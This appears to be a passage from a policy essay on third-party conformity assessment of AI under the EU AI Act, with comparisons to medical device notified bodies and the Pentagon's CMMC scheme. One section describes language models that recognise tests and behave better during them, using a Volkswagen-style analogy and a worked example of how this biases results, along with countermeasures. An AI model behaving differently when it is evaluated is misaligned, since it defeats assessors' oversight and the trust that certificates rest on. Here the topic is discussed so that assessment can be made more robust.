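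The critics' favourite example is the outside assessment of Facebook's privacy programme. Facebook settled charges with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, in 2011 and had to commission these assessments regularly. It chose the accounting firm PwC, which noted in 2013 that Facebook had supplied little evidence of checking what device makers did with the data Facebook gave them. Facebook responded by changing the standard for the next assessments, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*.

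PwC's report for the two years to February 2017 found Facebook's privacy controls effective enough to give "reasonable assurance". As Nextgov's *FTC's Facebook Audit Didn't Catch Cambridge Analytica Leaks* (2018) pointed out, Facebook had discovered in 2015 that an app developer had sold data on millions of users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

People draw at least three lessons from this. PwC may have gone easy on a client that had chosen and paid it. It may have been honest but assessed the wrong thing, by measuring Facebook's controls against Facebook's own standard. Or the failure may have been at the FTC, where officials who had a clean report had less reason to investigate. Any of these claims could be true without the others, and each calls for a different remedy, though sceptics often treat them as one.

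Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the AI Act for relying on private bodies under contract to the providers they assess. If the only problem is that these contracts bias the assessors, lawmakers can keep private assessors and have someone other than the provider choose and pay them, as researchers did with environmental auditors in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat.

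Client-paid auditors can be harsh and still have limited effect. In 2018 Facebook hired Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, to lead an audit of its record on civil rights. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* recounts that the 89-page report of July 2020 criticised the company severely, and that Facebook then declined to commit to all the changes the auditors wanted. Facebook had no obligation to do so.

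Paying PwC from public funds would not have changed what it examined. The German Marshall Fund cites a finding by the privacy scholar Chris Hoofnagle that Google submitted an assessment suggesting perfect compliance for a period in which it lost several court rulings, some of which suggested that it had broken wiretapping law. Google may well have met the goals it had set itself, so the remedy is to specify what assessors must test. The FTC tried to do this in its 2019 order against Facebook, which requires the assessor to do its own sampling and testing and not to rely mainly on managers' assertions.

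**Displaced enforcement.** Even an accurate certificate could do harm if it leads others to stop checking the firm. A regulator with few staff will investigate uncertified firms first, and a firm in court can present its certificate as proof that it took care, much as the employers Edelman studied presented their policies. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) prefer external audits to internal ones but argue that industry-led audits and standards undermine other efforts.

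On paper, the AI Act guards against this. Authorities can rebut the presumption of conformity and can act against a system that presents a risk even if it complies with the Act. Facebook's clean assessments also did not prevent a $5 billion FTC penalty in 2019. But the FTC opened that investigation only after journalists exposed the leak, so the assessments may have delayed enforcement.

### Public inspectors

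Many sceptics would hand the work to public inspectors, as the US Congress did with steamboats in 1852. Inspectors on a public salary don't lose a client when they fail a product. With legal powers, they can also arrive unannounced, follow a complaint beyond the agreed scope or order a product off the market, which a contractor cannot do. The state keeps what they learn and can use it to write better rules. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, made the case in the Daily Herald by asking whether the country wanted to oversee privacy "on the cheap" or "the right way".

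Assessing AI systems properly takes specialists whom governments struggle to hire, because AI developers pay engineers far more than ministries do. Under the AI Act, a single authority may have only a handful of specialists to cover AI used in hiring, credit and exam scoring. If a public inspector would never get to a system, it is better to have a private assessor examine it.

But the shortage is partly a political choice. The American agency that supervises national banks pays its examiners from fees it charges the banks, and sets their salaries outside the normal federal scale. A government could fund AI inspectors the same way, and AI firms would then pay for inspections without choosing their inspectors.

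Money would not resolve Power's objection, because it also applies to public inspectors. Public bodies did much of the checking that Power criticised, and an inspector with 300 systems to cover and two days for each will also rely on paperwork. Writing in The Independent in 1994, Power accepted that "very demanding" audits were often necessary but wanted them balanced with more local, face-to-face kinds of accountability. A new inspectorate would not automatically provide these.

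### What would count against the sceptics

The sceptical case becomes impossible to refute if sceptics take few reported problems as proof that assessors are lax and long reports as proof that they are producing paperwork. In *The audit society*, Power (2000) acknowledged that many of the book's claims needed more empirical support, including evidence from outside Britain. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2021) argued that auditing does not inherently subvert an organisation's values and may enhance them. The question is therefore under what conditions auditing subverts or enhances those values.

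Supporters and sceptics of mandated private assessment both expect a mandate to produce many certificates, so the number issued can't settle which side is right. New York City's published bias audits, for instance, support the case for mandates only if hiring became fairer.

The claim that assessors are biased toward the clients who choose and pay them would be much weaker if backchecks, in which someone independent repeats the assessor's measurements, gave much the same results. It would also be weaker if changing how assessors are chosen and paid did not change their reports. If that reform made the reports accurate and harm then fell, the claim of bias would hold, but it would be hard to argue that assessors had been looking at the wrong thing.

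If Power is right, firms can pass their assessments without becoming safer. Lower rates of injury, recalls or illegal pollution at assessed firms than at similar unassessed firms would be evidence against his thesis, provided someone other than the assessor collected the data. The firms need to be similar because careful firms are more likely to volunteer for assessment. The evidence would be especially strong if harm fell after assessors had examined only management systems.

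The claim that private assessment displaces public enforcement can be tested against how regulators and courts treat firms after they are certified. The claim would be weaker if authorities investigated certified firms as readily as comparable uncertified ones, used assessors' reports to open cases, and won those cases even when the firm produced its certificate in court.

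## Whether standards and test methods must come first

Even if assessors were paid from public funds, someone would first have to decide how accurate a hiring tool must be and find a sound way to measure that. People who want standards before mandates argue that even an honest, skilled assessor's verdict can be no better than the criterion behind it. If the law requires certificates before there are agreed criteria, assessors will have to guess, and clients will have little reason to prefer an assessor who admits to guessing.

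A bad early method can also last. Assessors train their staff in it and providers arrange their records around it, so both have a reason to oppose a better one.

### What an assessor needs

An assessor needs a requirement, a measurable criterion, a test method with a known error, and a pass mark. For a lift, the requirement might be that the car must not plunge if a rope breaks. The criterion is how far the car travels before its safety gear stops it. To test this, an inspector loads the car, trips the gear and measures the distance to within about a centimetre. The pass mark is the longest distance the standard allows.

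Article 15 of the AI Act requires software that looks for strokes on brain scans to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy. A usable criterion needs at least two numbers: the share of strokes the software flags and the share of healthy scans it doesn't flag. If the criterion included only the first, a provider could score 100 per cent by flagging every scan. To test the software, the assessor needs scans for which specialists have already settled whether there is a stroke, but specialists sometimes disagree.

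Chance adds more error. Suppose a standard required the software to flag at least 90 per cent of strokes, and an assessor tested it on 100 scans that each showed a stroke. Software that catches only 87 per cent in the long run would still pass nearly one time in four. With 1,000 such scans, it would pass less than one time in 300, but scans of confirmed strokes are expensive to collect. Adding scans from the same hospital would also not show whether the software does worse on another manufacturer's scanner.

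A test also needs a pass mark, and the right one depends on the hospital. A detection rate of 90 per cent might save lives in a hospital with no radiologist on duty at night, but it might cause deaths in one whose radiologists find 95 per cent unaided and begin to trust the software instead.

Article 15 also requires robustness, which is harder to test because nobody can list everything that could go wrong. A patient might move, a technician might change a setting, or a file might arrive damaged. Each assessor has to choose which disturbances to test, so whether the same software passes could depend on who assesses it.

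For the CV sorter, the problem starts with the training data. Article 10 requires the provider to examine this data for bias, but it usually records whom past recruiters chose, not who would have done the job well. The assessor therefore has no right answers to compare the tool's choices against. The assessor can compare shortlisting rates by age, but that does not establish which gaps are acceptable.

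Test methods for face recognition are much more mature. Engineers have long measured how often a system matches two different people and how often it fails to match two pictures of the same person, and the American standards institute NIST has run public tests for years. The AI Act puts emotion recognition in the same biometric category, but an assessor testing those systems rarely has a reliable record of what the person in the picture felt. The case for waiting for standards can therefore be strong for one system and weak for another in the same category.

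### The state of the European standards

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, assigned the AI work to a joint committee, JTC 21. By July 2026 the committee had published 18 documents and had 35 in development, according to Luxembourg's standards body (Portail Qualité, *AI Act and Standardization*, 2026). The published documents include background reports and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists. The status in late 2026 of the standards for the requirements that an assessor has to check is as follows ("prEN" marks a draft).

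| Subject | European standard | State |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system (Article 17) | EN 18286 | Published in July 2026, cited in the Official Journal in October |
| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| Datasets and bias (Article 10) | prEN 18284, prEN 18283 | In development |
| Logging, transparency, human oversight (Articles 12 to 14) | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | In development |
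| Accuracy of computer vision (Article 15) | prEN 18281 | In development |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18282 | In development |
| How to assess conformity | prEN 18285 | In development |

The Luxembourg list, which covers only the main projects, includes no European draft devoted to robustness. An international series of standards covers the robustness of neural networks, but following an international standard gives no presumption of conformity unless the EU adopts and cites it. An international committee is still writing the standard on measuring the accuracy of software that reads text, such as the CV sorter.

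The Commission cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, three months after its adoption, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard gives assessors a common basis for checking how a provider governs, documents and controls its development work. CEN-CENELEC's announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), says the standard "changes everything", but it applies to every sector alike and does not set limits for particular products, such as how many strokes a product may miss. The first standard to arrive concerns procedures and records, as Michael Power's work would lead one to expect.

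Part of the delay came about because the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the final Act appeared, so the committee began work on requirements that lawmakers could still change. The committee missed its first deadline, April 2025. The Commission renewed the request in June 2025, and the committee missed the new deadline too, whichever of two official dates is correct. The European Parliament gives August 2025 and a timeline from the Council of the EU gives August 2026, which is more plausible because the new request came only two months before the earlier date.

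In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the development of standards. Normally, national members comment on a draft in a public enquiry and later vote formally on the revised text. Under the exceptional procedure described in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that does well in the enquiry can skip the formal vote, and the committee leaves the comments for the next version. Assessors may therefore have to apply a standard whose known faults have not yet been corrected.

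The law firm CMS reported that the fast track covered drafts on trustworthiness, datasets and bias, and relied on a smaller group of drafters. Critics said this weakened the principle of consensus, and some of the drafters expected it to seriously harm standardisation. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the committee also set strict time limits for resolving comments. In November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

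EN 18286 gives a rough idea of the pace to expect. Its public enquiry was due to open in late 2025, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal about a year later. CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to enquiry in May 2026. At the same pace, it would reach the Official Journal around spring 2027, leaving providers and assessors roughly half a year to learn it before the first duties begin in December 2027. The Commission could also refuse to cite it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, officials review each finished standard for compatibility with the Act before it can give a presumption of conformity.

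### Procedures written for other products

Even with a full set of standards, assessors of AI in regulated products would have to follow procedures set by the product's own law. Jacobs and colleagues mapped these procedures and argue that many are poorly suited to AI.

The Commission advises lawmakers to match the conformity assessment procedure to the product's hazards. The law on recreational boats, for example, varies its procedures with the size of the boat, which does not change when the builder adds a self-learning steering system. Machinery and medical device laws make some allowance for AI, but most of the other product laws whose risk classes the AI Act borrows do not.

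The Act is also unclear where a product law, such as the toy directive, lets manufacturers skip third-party assessment if they follow harmonised standards. Read literally, the Act would not class AI in such a product as high-risk, because no law obliges the manufacturer to use a third party. Jacobs and colleagues reject this reading because it would leave part of Article 43 without effect. Their interpretation brings many more toys, machines and boats into the high-risk class.

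They criticise the procedures themselves because of two properties of AI. Some systems go on learning, so their behaviour next year may differ from their behaviour on the day of the test. Others are black boxes, so nobody can reliably predict their behaviour by inspecting them. In both cases, examining the product once proves little. The assessor also needs to know how the firm handles surprises, and has to come back later to check whether it does what it promised.

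The AI Act's third-party procedure, in Annex VII, provides for both, and surveillance visits can include new tests of the AI. The nearest equivalent in product law, module H1, is available only for some lifts and cableways.

The 2026 amendments added the quality management audit that several product procedures had lacked. But Jacobs and colleagues found that the Commission's proposal for that change deleted the clause that applied Annex VII's rules on examining and testing the AI to product assessments. Under the proposal, a manufacturer could obtain a certificate without any assessor having tested the AI if the product law relied on quality assurance alone.

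Internal control, the route for hiring and credit software, also has a gap, because the provider checks its quality management system once and the procedure has no equivalent of the later surveillance visits.

Jacobs and colleagues find the accreditation standards for assessors generally well suited to AI. Their employer applies those standards, and more surveillance would mean more work for the bodies it accredits, but their main point can be checked against the legal texts. If a procedure doesn't include surveillance, even a competent assessor who follows it will not see what the system does a year later.

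### How mature the methods are

Stroke software may perform well on stored images and badly in a hospital, because the scanner sends files in an unexpected format or because tired doctors stop questioning its output. An audit that covers only the model will miss these problems. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) screened 4,259 documents for audits that cover the links between a model, the rest of the system and its surroundings, and found 58.

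Nearly two-thirds of the 58 documents proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one. Together, the 58 covered 33 qualities, from technical performance to trust, with an average of seven per document and as many as 18 in one. Only about a third produced a categorical result, such as pass or fail. Fewer than half used the word "auditor", and most of those did not specify what position or qualifications an auditor should have. Two assessors who took their methods from this literature could assess the same product for almost entirely different qualities.

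Some of the audits also measured less than their stated scope. One was meant to cover systems that classify melanoma, a skin cancer, but reported only figures for the model, such as the share of cancers it detected. An assessor who relied on such figures for a notified body could certify software as accurate without learning whether it helps doctors make better diagnoses.

Davis and colleagues ran their searches in November 2024, so their review misses two years of work in a fast-moving field. It also leaves out formal technical standards. It is still good evidence that researchers had not agreed on a method by the time the EU made assessment compulsory.

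AI has been compared with aerospace, where independent auditors follow a recognised standard and test a whole system if the requirement concerns the whole system. But mature standards did not help in aerospace where people failed to apply them properly. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after Boeing had updated control software without adequate review and pilots had not learned to counter its errors.

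*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents and tests a method for outside assessors. The assessor identifies who led, designed, built, deployed and used a system, and whom it affects. The assessor then interviews people, with questions for each role, and collects data, code and documents. Using a grid, the assessor grades each stage of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate marks for the team's process and its results. The final report gives one of four overall verdicts, the lowest being that the assessor had too little access to judge.

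The researchers applied the method to a company's tool for tagging business documents, which the company had already withdrawn, and to a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second, and found real problems. Managers had pushed for the document tool largely to show they were doing something with AI, with little evidence that it was feasible. One user of the housing tool wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out.

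These findings are useful, but they came from talking to staff. Kim and colleagues did not collect performance records, data or documentation in the pilots, so they left the half of the grid used to grade outcomes largely untested. They applied the method themselves and describe their evidence as exploratory. PwC, which sells assurance, sponsors the university centre that funded part of the work.

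The grid also leaves much to judgement. It defines a system's fit with the organisation as "basic" if the system "somewhat fits" the business model and "intermediate" if it "mostly fits". Three of the six outside experts the team consulted expected errors because assessors would differ in skill, judge inconsistently or prepare poorly. One thought the consequences could be "quite severe" for a risky system.

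### Certifying something that changes

A certified lift changes through wear, but a certified AI system can also change through retraining. The CV sorter, for example, might retrain itself each month on the applicants whom recruiters hired. Recruiters interview only people it ranked highly, so its new training data leave out applicants it rejected who would have done well. A slight bias toward younger applicants can therefore grow even if nobody at the provider changes the code.

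Because the AI Act requires no new assessment for changes planned in advance, the assessor of a learning system has to approve a range of future behaviour. One workable approach is to set tests that the system must pass before each update goes live, and to check later that the provider ran them. The assessor should keep some test cases secret, because a provider that sees them all can tune the system to pass them.

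Often the change comes from another company. Many products now run on a general-purpose model that the product's maker neither built nor controls. Davis and colleagues report that Belo, an Argentine financial start-up, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. Such a firm might switch to another model within days, and the test results on its certificate would then describe a product it no longer sells. Davis and colleagues add that the AI Act leaves unclear how much a firm can modify someone else's model before the firm takes on legal duties.

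**Models that detect a test** pose a different problem, because they may behave differently during an assessment than in normal use. Volkswagen deliberately programmed diesel cars with software that detected the conditions of an emissions test and cut pollution until the test ended. A language model can do something similar without anyone intending it. Its training data includes many descriptions of AI tests, and developers have reported that some models behave better when their output mentions being tested.

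The effect on a test result can be large. Suppose a model gives harmful advice in 5 per cent of real conversations, recognises 80 per cent of test conversations as tests, and never gives harmful advice in those it recognises. The assessor will observe a failure rate of only 1 per cent. Running more of the same tests would make that figure more precise but would not correct the bias.

The risk that a system will behave differently when tested applies mainly to products built on language models, since a narrow image classifier can't recognize that it is being assessed. To address this risk, an assessor can disguise tests as ordinary use or compare test results with a sample of records from real use. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, which could provide that sample if the assessor has a right to see them.

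### Why waiting may not help

Defenders of early mandates reply that standards often grow out of experience with compulsory rules. America's national boiler code, for example, came eight years after the Massachusetts rules. The engineers who wrote it could draw on what inspectors had already seen, and manufacturers facing different rules from state to state had reason to want one code.

The steamboat law of 1838, which made inspections compulsory without prescribing a test, supports the opposite conclusion. The difference may be that the Massachusetts rules already specified what a safe boiler was and drew on decades of insurers' inspections. AI assessors in 2026 have less to build on.

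The European standards offer more recent evidence that deadlines work. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 three weeks before the high-risk duties were originally due to begin, and they introduced the fast track expressly to support the Act. Without a deadline, the committee might still be discussing the first draft. But the same pressure led it to postpone dealing with comments. Lawmakers have since moved the start date, which weakens both the pressure and assessors' reasons to invest.

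The need for access to real systems is a better argument for acting early. Test methods improve when people try them on real systems, but firms rarely give outsiders access voluntarily. One expert Kim and colleagues interviewed, a lawyer at a large car company, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. The researchers also note that outsiders struggle to see how systems perform unless the law gives them access. Test methods may therefore never be ready if testing on real products has to wait for them.

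Lawmakers could separate measurement from certification. They could first require providers to let outsiders run specified tests and publish the results, then set a pass mark once there are enough results to show what good systems achieve. New York City's rule for hiring tools takes this approach, requiring auditors to calculate selection rates for different groups but setting no minimum. Measuring first would not protect anyone from a bad product in the meantime, but neither would a certificate based on a guessed pass mark, and the published figures would not look like a guarantee.

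### Giving several assessors the same system

If several assessors independently evaluated the same AI system, with the same documents and access, comparing their verdicts could show how much the missing standards matter. Testing laboratories in other fields routinely make such comparisons using identical samples. Kim and colleagues did not make one, and no one appears to have published one for assessments under the AI Act.

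The raw rate of agreement can mislead. Suppose two assessors each examine 100 systems, pass 90 of them, and reach the same verdict on 84. That sounds respectable, but two assessors who passed 90 per cent of systems at random would agree on about 82. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this example it is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. Each assessor failed ten systems, but only two systems failed both assessments, so a provider's result would depend largely on which assessor it used.

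Assessors can also agree and all be wrong, for instance if each checks only that a bias procedure exists. The organisers should therefore include systems with planted faults, such as a CV sorter trained to mark down older applicants, and count how many assessors find the faults. For systems already in use, they could check whether those that passed later fail less often than those that did not pass.

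If assessors without a common standard already agree and find the planted faults, there is little reason to wait for one. If they disagree at first but converge once they all use the same test method and pass mark, they lacked standards. If they converge without a standard after a few rounds of comparing notes, that would support those who expect competence to come with practice. And if they still disagree when they have a good standard, something else must be the cause, perhaps their skill or who pays them.

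## Whether enough qualified assessors can be supplied in time

Even good standards and test methods require people to apply them, and lawmakers can set a start date much faster than firms can train assessors. The EU, for example, tightened its medical device rules in 2017, ran short of notified bodies and postponed its deadlines. In 2025, the notified bodies began laying off staff. Many of them are likely to assess the AI in medical products too, so these problems are directly relevant to the AI Act.

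### How the EU ran short of notified bodies

The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 followed a scandal over French breast implants filled with industrial silicone. It required more clinical evidence and moved many products, including much software, out of the class that manufacturers may assess themselves. A companion regulation on laboratory tests raised the share of tests that needed assessment by a notified body from about 8 per cent to about 80 per cent.

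While demand grew, no notified body could carry its old designation over to the new EU rules. Each had to apply again and satisfy a joint team of national and Commission experts, and the first designation came in January 2019, about fourteen months after applications opened. *Notified bodies concerned with lack of MDR/IVDR applications as deadlines approach* (Al-Faruque, 2024) reports that only 18 bodies had a designation for devices in 2020, well under half the number under the old rules. Four bodies had a designation for laboratory tests.

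Manufacturers could keep selling products under their old certificates until May 2024 at the latest. By October 2022 they had filed 8,120 applications under the new device rules, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which tracks notified bodies for the Commission. Hospitals feared losing products they had used safely for years.

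Lawmakers responded with Regulation (EU) 2023/607, which took effect in March 2023. It gave makers of the riskiest devices until the end of 2027 and most others until the end of 2028. To qualify, a manufacturer had to apply to a notified body by 26 May 2024 and sign a contract with one by 26 September 2024.

### From backlog to layoffs

The number of notified bodies for devices and laboratory tests grew from 39 in spring 2023 to 53 in early 2026. By 28 February 2026, manufacturers had filed 31,902 applications under the device regulation, and notified bodies had issued 12,036 certificates for quality management systems and 6,203 for products.

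Waiting times are a better guide to the backlog than the gap of about 13,700 between applications and certificates. One application can lead to several certificates, more than 9,700 of the applications concerned changes to existing certificates, and the application total includes those that notified bodies refused or manufacturers withdrew. From the day both sides signed the contract, 62 per cent of notified bodies took 13 to 18 months to issue a new quality-system certificate. Where the product also needed its own certificate, 41 per cent took longer than 18 months.

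*Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that notified bodies cut staff in 2025 for the first time in over a decade, despite these long waits. Team-NB, the European association of medical device notified bodies, found that its members had 8 per cent fewer employees doing conformity assessment and 21 per cent fewer subcontractors. It blamed a fall in submissions, which it expected to continue, and warned that some bodies might have to close. New assessors need 12 to 18 months of training, so the bodies could not quickly rebuild their workforce.

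Their output had hardly fallen. Team-NB's count of certificates doubled in 2024 and rose by only 45 per cent in 2025, which sounds like a sharp slowdown, but these appear to be running totals. On that reading, its members issued roughly 5,600 certificates in 2024 and 5,200 in 2025. The bigger change was in new work. The Austrian survey's figures imply that manufacturers lodged nearly 5,800 device applications in the four months to June 2024, around the filing deadline, and about 3,300 in the whole year to February 2026. (Changes in how one body counted make the second figure somewhat too low.)

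### Why the work dried up

At first, there were clearly too few assessors. Al-Faruque cites an estimate that more than 25,000 old certificates were due to expire, and eighteen bodies could not have renewed them all. But by May 2024, a shortage of assessors was a much less convincing explanation. Gert Bos, who runs a consultancy for device makers, told Al-Faruque that there were apparently enough people and that the main problem was "the delay in getting dossiers to the notified body". Some assessors already had too little work because manufacturers had asked to put applications on hold or were slow to answer questions.

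Notified bodies in the survey also gave their reasons for refusing applications. They cited a lack of resources 30 times out of 524, incomplete applications 131 times, and products outside the scope of their designation 156 times. The figure of 30 understates the shortage, since an overbooked body can quote a long wait and let the client go elsewhere instead of refusing the application. Even so, such a low figure is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage in 2026.

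Incomplete files waste the time of the available assessors. In February 2026 only 14 of 52 notified bodies said that more than half of the submissions they received were complete, compared with 10 of 32 in October 2022, so three years of practice had brought no visible improvement. Team-NB says that 42 per cent of files for laboratory tests lack three-quarters of the required information. Most makers of these tests had never dealt with a notified body before, which is also true of most AI providers.

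All of this evidence comes from the notified bodies, who would rather blame their clients than themselves. A manufacturer might answer that the requirements are unclear, or that one notified body asks for documents that another doesn't. If assessors disagree about what a complete file contains, part of the problem is a lack of common criteria, which more staff would not fix.

The extended deadlines explain much of the timing. Manufacturers had to apply and sign a contract in 2024 but could then wait years to submit the full file, and many did only the minimum. The Commission's December 2025 proposal for lighter device rules gave them another reason to wait, because a firm assessed under the old rules may pay for more than it needs. Team-NB expects submissions to keep falling until lawmakers vote. Some files will never come, as Eglovitch cites a study for the Commission in which more than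 half of device companies had reduced their product ranges because of the new rules.

The shortage was therefore real but temporary, and the measure that relieved it also removed the work that would have paid for more assessors. Notified bodies that hired as fast as they could, based only on conditions in 2022, would have regretted it three years later.

### A queue that turns into a surplus

A single deadline can produce a shortage of assessors and, soon afterwards, a surplus. Suppose a new law makes 3,000 files due on the same day, and there are 400 assessors who can each handle three files a year. Their employers immediately hire 200 more, who need a year of training. From the second year on, 600 new files arrive each year.

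| Year | Files to assess | Trained assessors | Files they could handle | Files left waiting at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 400 | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 2,400 | 600 | 1,800 | 600 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 600 | 1,800 | 0 |
| 4 onwards | 600 | 600 | 1,800 | 0 |

The queue clears halfway through the third year. After that, 200 assessors are enough to do all the work, which leaves the other 400 idle. Even the 400 assessors at the start were twice as many as are needed to meet the law's requirements in the long run.

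This works out badly for the recruits, who train for a year and are then busy for only 18 months. If training takes 18 months, the queue clears 15 months after they qualify, so they spend longer training than working. Without them, though, the last files would not be assessed until the end of the fourth year.

Incomplete files make the queue longer. If half of all files need a second review that takes half as long as the first, the average file takes a quarter more work. The original 400 assessors would then get through 960 files a year instead of 1,200, the same drop in output as losing 80 assessors.

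Now suppose that lawmakers respond to the 1,800 files waiting at the end of the first year by postponing the deadline by four years. If manufacturers spread those files evenly over the extra time, 450 arrive each year along with the 600 new ones. Handling 1,050 files a year takes 350 assessors. The 200 recruits who finish their training in the week of the postponement have no work.

Real queues are more complicated, mostly in ways that make the swings worse. Manufacturers don't spread their files evenly. Assessors specialise, so a person trained to judge heart valves can't easily take over a queue of software. Certificates also expire, so a rush in one year leads to a rush of renewals several years later.

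### Postponement as a penalty on early investors

Postponing a compliance deadline favours the assessment firms that ignored it. When the work arrives, they can hire the people whom better-prepared rivals trained and then laid off.

Suppose training an assessor costs €100,000 and earns the firm €150,000 if demand arrives on time, but nothing if lawmakers postpone the requirement. Training the assessor is then profitable only if the chance of postponement is below one in three. The EU moved the start of its medical device rules from 2020 to 2021 because of the pandemic, extended the deadline for old certificates in 2023, and postponed the AI Act's assessment duties in 2026. Given this record, an assessment firm could reasonably put the chance of another delay above one in three.

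The same reasoning applies to the firms that need certificates. A manufacturer that prepared early for the device rules spent money years before its competitors had to. If most manufacturers expect another delay, few will be ready, which will give lawmakers good reason to grant one.

A postponement can still be the right decision. In 2023, keeping the original deadline might have taken useful devices away from patients, which would have been worse than wasting some training. But after a postponement, fewer assessors will believe the next deadline, and lawmakers rarely take this into account.

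### The Pentagon's cybersecurity scheme

The United States has had a similar experience with its defence contractors. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) began in 2020, after the Defense Department's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently follow the security rules in their contracts. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the congressional watchdog GAO, describes the plan. Contractors with the least sensitive data would assess themselves against 15 requirements. Most contractors holding sensitive defence information would need Level 2 certification, which requires a private assessor to check them against 110 requirements every three years. The government itself would assess contractors holding the most critical information.

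The Pentagon simplified the scheme in 2021 after complaints from small firms, completed the rule in 2024, and began a three-year rollout on 10 November 2025. Phase I relied mainly on self-assessment. Phase II, with compulsory private assessments, was to begin on 10 November 2026.

About 80,000 contractors would need CMMC Level 2 certification, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*. In December 2025 there were 92 authorised assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors. By May 2026, ExecutiveGov counted 103 organisations. Organisations applying for authorisation first had to pass a government assessment of their own security, and 14 were waiting for theirs when GAO collected its figures.

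GAO found that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials said that they could not control private capacity and could waive the requirement if necessary. GAO replied that waivers would not cure a shortage and that too many would defeat the purpose of the scheme. GAO also noted that assessors were working to a version of the security standard that the government's standards institute had replaced in May 2024. Updating the training and exams for a new version could take up to a year.

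Companies that sell compliance services disputed that assessors were in short supply. ISI's *CMMC Bottleneck* reports that assessors completed 125 certifications in February 2026, 8 per cent of the 1,496 they had capacity for. Contractors were not ready, so assessors filled their time with advice and mock assessments. Summit 7's *CMMC Phase 2 Suspended with 60 Day Review* calls the shortage a myth because there were enough qualified people in April 2026 to form about 255 assessment teams.

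These claims are compatible because the scheme had far more assessors than it could use in early 2026 but far too few for its planned size. Even at the full 1,496 a month, assessors would need nearly four and a half years to certify 80,000 contractors once. Since certificates last three years, about 27,000 would come up for renewal each year, against a capacity of about 18,000. Even that capacity is probably generous, since each of Summit 7's 255 teams would have to finish almost six assessments a month. George Mason University's *CMMC Phase 2 Delay* (2026) also describes both contractor readiness and assessor capacity as uneven.

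A gradual rollout could have closed that gap by giving assessment firms time to hire as new contracts required more contractors to hold certificates. But the Pentagon suspended the rollout on 13 July 2026, four months before Phase II was due to begin. The official announcement, the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), attributes the suspension to prohibitive costs and bureaucracy and does not mention a lack of assessors. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out*, lists a shortage of assessors among the reasons, while CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* identifies the effect on small businesses as the main one.

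The reason for the suspension made little difference to assessors. The Cyber AB, the scheme's accreditation body, said in its *Statement on the Department of War’s Suspension of CMMC Phase II Requirements* that it was "surprised and disappointed in yet another momentary pause", and pointed to the immense investment that companies had already made. It is much harder for an assessment firm to predict whether the next officials will still want the scheme than to estimate how many contractors will need assessment and how long training takes.

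Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reports that the Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and that over half favoured the suspension. People who object to a rule are more likely to write in, so this is weak evidence of what contractors as a whole think. Assessors asked how the Pentagon would now know whether contractors followed the rules. For now, it relies on self-assessments and a limited number of government-led checks, much as it did before the inspector general found that contractors followed the rules poorly.

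In late October, a task force set out short- and medium-term steps for the programme (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026). According to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, they include more consistent guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security frameworks, and possibly a narrower restart of Phase II. By the end of the month, the Pentagon had not approved any of these options or set a new date. Assessment firms that had been hiring for 10 November 2026 therefore got no compulsory work on that date.

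If the scheme returns, it may need assessors with different skills. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, told a cybersecurity conference in September 2026 that the department wanted to move from "point-in-time assessments" to continuous checks, Harper reports.

### How far the AI Act has got

Member states were supposed to have authorities ready to designate AI assessors by 2 August 2025. Many missed the date, which was one reason for the 2026 postponement. Team-NB warns that designation procedures can begin only once the EU and the member states have adopted the implementing rules, which it thinks might happen in early 2027. That would leave about eighteen months to designate notified bodies and have them assess AI in medical devices before the duties begin on 2 August 2028.

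The device rules suggest this period is too short. If the first AI designation also took fourteen months, it would come in spring 2028. A new device certificate typically takes another 13 to 18 months, so an assessment that started then would finish between spring and autumn 2029.

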